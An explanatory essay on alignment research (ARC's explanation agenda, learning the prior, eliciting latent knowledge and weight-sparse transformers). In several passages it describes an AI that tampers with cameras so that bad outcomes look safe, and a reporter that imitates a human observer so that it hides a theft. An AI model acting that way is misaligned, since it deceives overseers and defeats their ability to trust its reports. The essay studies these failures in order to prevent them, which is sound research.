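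In 2026 an ARC researcher replied that the plan no longer seems to need capacity allocation when finding explanations of the model. E records all the structure the model has learned in one shared explanation, rather than picking out behaviors to explain, and leaves the unstructured details to the estimator. Under this plan, a hidden motive should be in the explanation because it is part of what the model learned, even if it never affected a test result.

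This is an improvement because it replaces a vague question about importance with a definite target. But it only works if E has the resources to record everything. A developer willing to accept 10% overhead, but not 100%, might have to choose what to leave out, and the question of importance would return. The reply also makes E's task larger, because E now has to explain the whole model, while under the earlier plan it could succeed by explaining only the dangerous tenth.

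The researcher accepts that these changes make ARC's agenda look much more ambitious, but hopes they move the difficulty to an earlier step that ARC can test, which is explaining networks in purely computational settings.

### Could there be no way to tell?

Christiano warned in 2022 that if E can't find explanations, training a program to recognize bad behavior without them might fail for the same reason.

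Suppose an AI predicts the results of each possible action, and we choose actions after which it predicts the cameras will show happy people. Some of these actions keep people safe, and others tamper with the cameras. Christiano calls the conjecture that we can efficiently find explanations specific enough to separate the two kinds of action "tractability of explanation". He distinguishes it from "tractability of discrimination", the conjecture that we can efficiently find a program that separates them, whether or not we can explain why it works.

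ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the second conjecture with a test for prime numbers. To test n, we pick a random number a below n, calculate aⁿ and divide it by n. The number n passes if the remainder is a. For n = 7 and a = 2, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2, so 7 passes. For n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 8, so 15 fails.

Every prime passes this test for every a, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. So a number can pass the test for two different reasons, and the result is the same for both.

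This hardly matters if we test numbers at random, because there are 78,498 primes below a million and only 43 Carmichael numbers. It matters much more if we search for a number that passes and has a property rare among primes. For example, if we look for a multiple of 7 above 7 that passes for every a, we will find only Carmichael numbers, starting with 1,729. A search for actions that lead to happy faces on camera could likewise end up with tampering, if keeping people safe is harder.

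Better tests exist for primes. One uses the fact that if n is an odd prime, the only numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. When we calculate powers of 2 for n = 561, we get the remainder 67, and 67² = 4,489 leaves a remainder of 1, so 561 can't be prime. But mathematicians didn't have tests like this until the 1970s, long after they knew the simpler one, and there is no obvious way to turn the simpler test into a better one automatically.

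An AI could be in the same position if gradient descent found the simple test and nobody could find the better one. To rule this out, Christiano would like to describe the better test with fewer additional parameters than the simple test has. The description might only specify which steps of the simple test should use random values. By the same reasoning as for explanations, finding the better test should then take no longer than finding the simple one did. But gradient descent could still have more trouble finding the better test.

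Christiano knew of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient program can tell them apart. Even so, he guessed in the post that there is only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

One commenter proposed a counterexample from algebra. In arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1, the formula x² − x equals 0 for both values of x, although it isn't the formula "0". A formula can pass a test for being different from "0" either because it sometimes equals 1 or because, like x² − x, it always equals 0 without being the formula "0". With many variables, there is probably no efficient way to tell which. One could object that these are not really two mechanisms, and that objection is hard to settle without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms".

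If discrimination is intractable, gradient descent couldn't learn to make the distinction even if people knew whether each past action had kept anyone safe, because no small and fast enough program can make it. Asking the AI wouldn't help either, since in an important sense it wouldn't know. Debate would also have trouble if the best plans came from such an AI. Christiano thinks debate might then produce less capable systems without approving any tampering, but that this could also be catastrophic if other developers didn't accept the same limits.

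The two conjectures are not equivalent. The better prime test shows that 561 is composite without explaining why it passed the simpler one, so we may be able to distinguish mechanisms that we can't explain. But Christiano considers the conjectures very similar, and expects that a good argument that discrimination is tractable would more likely than not suggest that explanation is too. So if explanations are impossible to find, the reason may be that no efficient method can distinguish an action that keeps people safe from one that only looks safe on camera.

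## Can a model be trained so that its explanation stays small?

So far, training could find any weights that worked, and the explanation had to account for them afterward. We could instead restrict training to models that come with an explanation people can use. For example, we could make a chess program judge positions using only a book of written advice, and search for the book that leads to the best judgments. People could then read the reasons for the 70%, but the program might judge positions less well than an unrestricted network.

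### Searching for a text

Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) proposes a search of this kind, and Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) explains a simplified version with an example about dogs. Suppose we have labeled photos of many breeds, and every husky in them is standing on snow. An ordinary network might learn that a photo with a white lower half shows a husky, which fails when a husky stands on grass. Even people who have never seen a husky would think the word more likely refers to a kind of dog than to a kind of background.

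The method makes use of this sense of plausibility. Instead of searching for weights, we search for a text z, such as a guide to dog breeds. People judge how plausible z is before seeing any data. They also judge how likely each label is for a given photo if z is true. The best text is the one that maximizes

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where x is a photo, y is its label, and the sum runs over all the labeled photos. Nobody has to think about more than one photo at a time. Since people can't judge every photo with every candidate text, networks learn to imitate their judgments. Once the search has found the best text, people use it to label a random sample of new photos, and another network learns to label the rest in the same way.

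If we reverse the sign and measure in bits, the formula gives a total surprise, as in surprise accounting. Here, though, the text explains the data rather than a model's behavior, and people decide how surprising it is. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Text | Its own surprise (bits) | Probability it gives each correct label | Total for 100 photos (bits) | Total for 1,000 photos (bits) |
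|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 10 | 90% | 25 | 162 |
| The same, with details of the ears, tail and markings | 25 | 95% | 32 | 99 |
| If the lower half of the photo is white, the dog is a husky | 30 | 95% | 37 | 104 |

The short description wins with 100 photos, but the detailed one wins with 1,000 because its better fit then outweighs its extra length. The text about snow fits the photos as well as the detailed description, so it loses only because people find it less plausible. If it fitted slightly better, giving each correct label a probability of 96%, it would win with 1,000 photos, with a total of 89 bits. Given enough data, a misleading pattern can therefore win even when people judge plausibility well.

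The method also guarantees good answers only on average. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined a network that learns from N human answers, then answers 10N more questions, with a 1 in 10N chance of a catastrophic answer to each question. If N is 1,000, the network has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that preventing such rare failures would take other methods.

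Finding a good text may also be much harder than training a network, because gradient descent can't adjust words a little at a time. Christiano suggests having people propose texts and changes to them, then training a network to imitate their proposals. Barnes describes the whole method as a research proposal rather than an algorithm.

### How long would the text have to be?

Some data has a very short explanation. For the movements of the planets, z could be the laws of physics. But for chess, a few pages of advice would be a poor substitute for experience. Christiano points out that a person who has read z would not predict even as well as someone who had practiced on the data for years.

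To do better, z might have to be a whole library of facts and rules of thumb. Christiano thought in 2020 that it could be many orders of magnitude larger than the network that uses it, perhaps trillions of words. A trillion words at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, 100 times as much as our model with ten billion weights. A network would produce any part of this text on request, so nobody would write it all down, and the stored object could be much smaller.

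In later comments on the post, Christiano expected z to be about as large as the network's weights, because the weights already summarize the training data and z only has to do as well as they do. Christiano added that a z this good might have to look quite a lot like a neural network's weights.

Part of the problem is that some knowledge is hard to put into words. Barnes imagines a blind person labeling photos from written instructions. The instructions would be extremely long, because they would have to explain how to go through the pixels, calculate where the edges are and combine them into shapes. People who can see don't need those instructions, but they have no similar ability for understanding, for example, how proteins fold.

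Barnes therefore considers making z a neural network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 detects dog ears". People could run the network without understanding every calculation, but they would judge whether the notes fit the weights. They might reject a "husky detector" that responds to snow but ignores ears and tails. Some evidence suggests that people can learn from a network this way. Researchers at OpenAI built a collection of images showing what the neurons in several vision networks respond to, and Barnes reports that they learned a lot from it about how to tell dog breeds apart. But an annotated network is at least as large as the network alone, and Barnes doesn't know what notes would give people access to everything the network has learned.

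### Reading a text as large as a model

Barnes and Christiano hoped that learning the prior would help people trust a model's learned judgments. But if z is as large as a library, people need help to use it. Christiano originally planned to have two AIs debate what to predict about x if everything in z is true, quoting short passages from z to the judge. The AIs would also have to debate whether z is plausible.

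Obfuscated arguments can return here. Suppose z is a medical library with a million claims, each plausible by itself, and a few of them together imply that a dangerous treatment is safe. An honest debater may know from experience that the treatment is dangerous but be unable to find the claims that imply otherwise. Checking every pair of claims for contradictions would take about 500 billion comparisons, and the problem might only appear when we combine five claims.

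The mistake will show up in the labeled data if it leads to bad predictions there. But the method relies on people's sense of plausibility in exactly the cases that the data can't settle, as with the husky on grass. If the treatment is new, the data may contain no patients who received it, and the false claims won't worsen z's fit to the data.

Christiano said in the comments that he had moved away from the idea of an enormous z, partly because of such problems. He wanted to start with people who have plenty of time to study a z as large as the weights, and expected that extending the method to people with limited time would then be straightforward. This seems optimistic. Twenty gigabytes of English is about 3.3 billion words, which would take one person around 90 years to read full-time. A thousand people could finish in five weeks, but each would see only a thousandth of the text and would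 probably not notice when claims in different parts combine into something false.

### Rewarding an explanation for compressing the model

The most useful z might be short, and people could still learn very little from it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of an instruction to run a certain physics simulation because it works well. People could follow the instruction and get good predictions, but they would need a translator to learn what the simulation implies about anything they care about.

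In the same report, the AI that guards a diamond has a predictor that forecasts what the cameras will show. It also has a reporter that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train the reporter on cases they understand, but two very different reporters would do well on those cases. An honest reporter translates the information in the predictor's internal state, while an imitator answers as a person watching only the predicted footage would. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the cameras so that the footage looks normal, the imitator will answer that the diamond is safe.

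One proposal uses compression to tell the honest reporter from the imitator. The honest reporter depends on many details of this particular predictor and would produce nonsense with most others, while the imitator works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. Christiano and his coauthors therefore suggest penalizing a reporter by its length and by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. This favors a reporter that helps to compress the predictor, because anyone who has the reporter only needs to specify which of the compatible predictors is right.

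For example, suppose the predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe by itself. The honest reporter takes 500 bits and works with 2⁴⁰⁰ predictors, so picking one of them takes another 400 bits, for a total of 900. The imitator takes 100 bits but works with 2⁹⁰⁰ predictors, for a total of 1,000, so the honest reporter has the shorter total description.

The counterexample is an imitator that has memorized the predictor. It checks whether it is reading that predictor and outputs nonsense if it isn't. It therefore works with exactly one predictor, so only its own length counts. Here, that is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 bits, which is still worse than the honest reporter. But a huge predictor can have a short description, for instance if it simulates every atom with the same few laws of physics. If 200 bits can describe it, the memorizing imitator takes 300 bits in total, while the honest reporter takes 500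 before we count the predictors.

The report still considers the idea promising when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which may be the usual case. For simple predictors, it suggests shortening the honest reporter too. The reporter could state that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle, and then search the predictor for something that fits, instead of spelling out how the predictor represents them. A few facts might be enough to identify diamonds. The search would have to be set up so that it can't find the imitator instead, and the authors don't know whether that is possible.

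Contestants in ARC's competition on this problem proposed the related idea of rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a simple way for a reporter to cheat. The reporter can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the footage. Its answers then depend heavily on that state without revealing what the state means.

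### Networks with most of their connections removed

We can also make the model itself simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, and they gradually lowered the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so its role is easier to trace.

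The team wrote 20 simple tasks with two answers each, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could do it while every other part was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another has a positive output if the mark is double and a negative output if it is single. A later part of the network finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. In a network with room for 400 million weights, identifying each connection takes about 29 bits and giving its value takes 16 more, so describing the whole circuit takes about 400 bits.

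Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. The team predicted that a very long list would weaken this signal and cause mistakes. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. Ideally, an argument for a learned judgment would also show where the judgment will fail.

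But these tasks hardly involve intuitive judgment, since a programmer could state the rule for almost all of them. The most intuitive task is guessing from a file's name whether a program will read the file or write to it. No rule settles this, though a name like "results" might suggest writing. The team worked out three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The circuit for the file-name task wasn't one of them.

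The team also kept some of the memorized knowledge out of the sparse network by storing it in a separate table, with no entries forced to zero, that records which tokens tend to follow which. The table has about 4.2 million entries with the team's vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, and would have 2.5 billion with a vocabulary of 50,000. This is a reasonable way to handle facts like "Obama" following "Barack", but it makes them readable without making them more compact.

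Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Better software could narrow the gap, but some of it comes from the hardware. One common AI chip does about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on anything else. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones, and they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

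### Are the remaining weights easier to explain?

A circuit explains how the network does one task, but a weight in that circuit may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a single short rule can describe when a weight matters across all text. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the network's predictions changed, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules for those places. In a network trained on simple stories, for example, one weight mattered near words like "called" and "shouted". A rule passed if it accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect and still did so on new text.

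About 15% of the nonzero weights passed in one of OpenAI's sparse models. The sparse story model, built by the researcher Drori, combines a sparse core with an ordinary output layer, which recovers more of the lost ability. In that model 9.6% passed, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary version. About a quarter of the weights with a large effect on predictions passed in the sparse models.

So sparse training makes weights much easier to describe, but most of them still have no known short description. The rules also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. A complete set of rules would take about four times as much space as the weights themselves. If one weight in a hundred is nonzero, recording the position and value of each nonzero weight takes about 24 bits, while a ten-word description of it takes about 100 bits at ten bits per word.

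### Does the simpler model keep the judgment?

Gao and colleagues found some encouraging evidence that sparse and ordinary models are mostly bad at predicting the same tokens. The similarity is about as strong as between two ordinary models trained from different random weights. For small models of code, then, sparsity seems to increase the compute needed for judgments without changing them much.

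We don't know if this would still be true for a strong model. Gao and colleagues expect that complicated behaviors would have extremely large circuits even if all goes well, and they accept that some may have no simple description. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. This approach keeps the original model's judgment, but the sparse model explains it only as far as the bridges are accurate.

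A short text has a more basic problem with judgments that combine many weak regularities. Suppose a chess network uses a million of them. Each takes 30 bits to state and reduces uncertainty about a game's result by an average of half a millionth of a bit per position. In a dataset of ten million positions, each regularity saves only 5 bits, fewer than it takes to state, so the best text leaves them all out. Together they would have saved half a bit per position, which is a lot for predicting who will win.

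With a billion positions, each regularity saves 500 bits, and the best text includes all of them. This adds 30 million bits, or about three million words, which is still much shorter than the weights of a large network. A determined person could read that much, about thirty long books, but nobody could weigh a million small considerations for every position. People would need a program to do it, and that program would have to do much of what the original network did.
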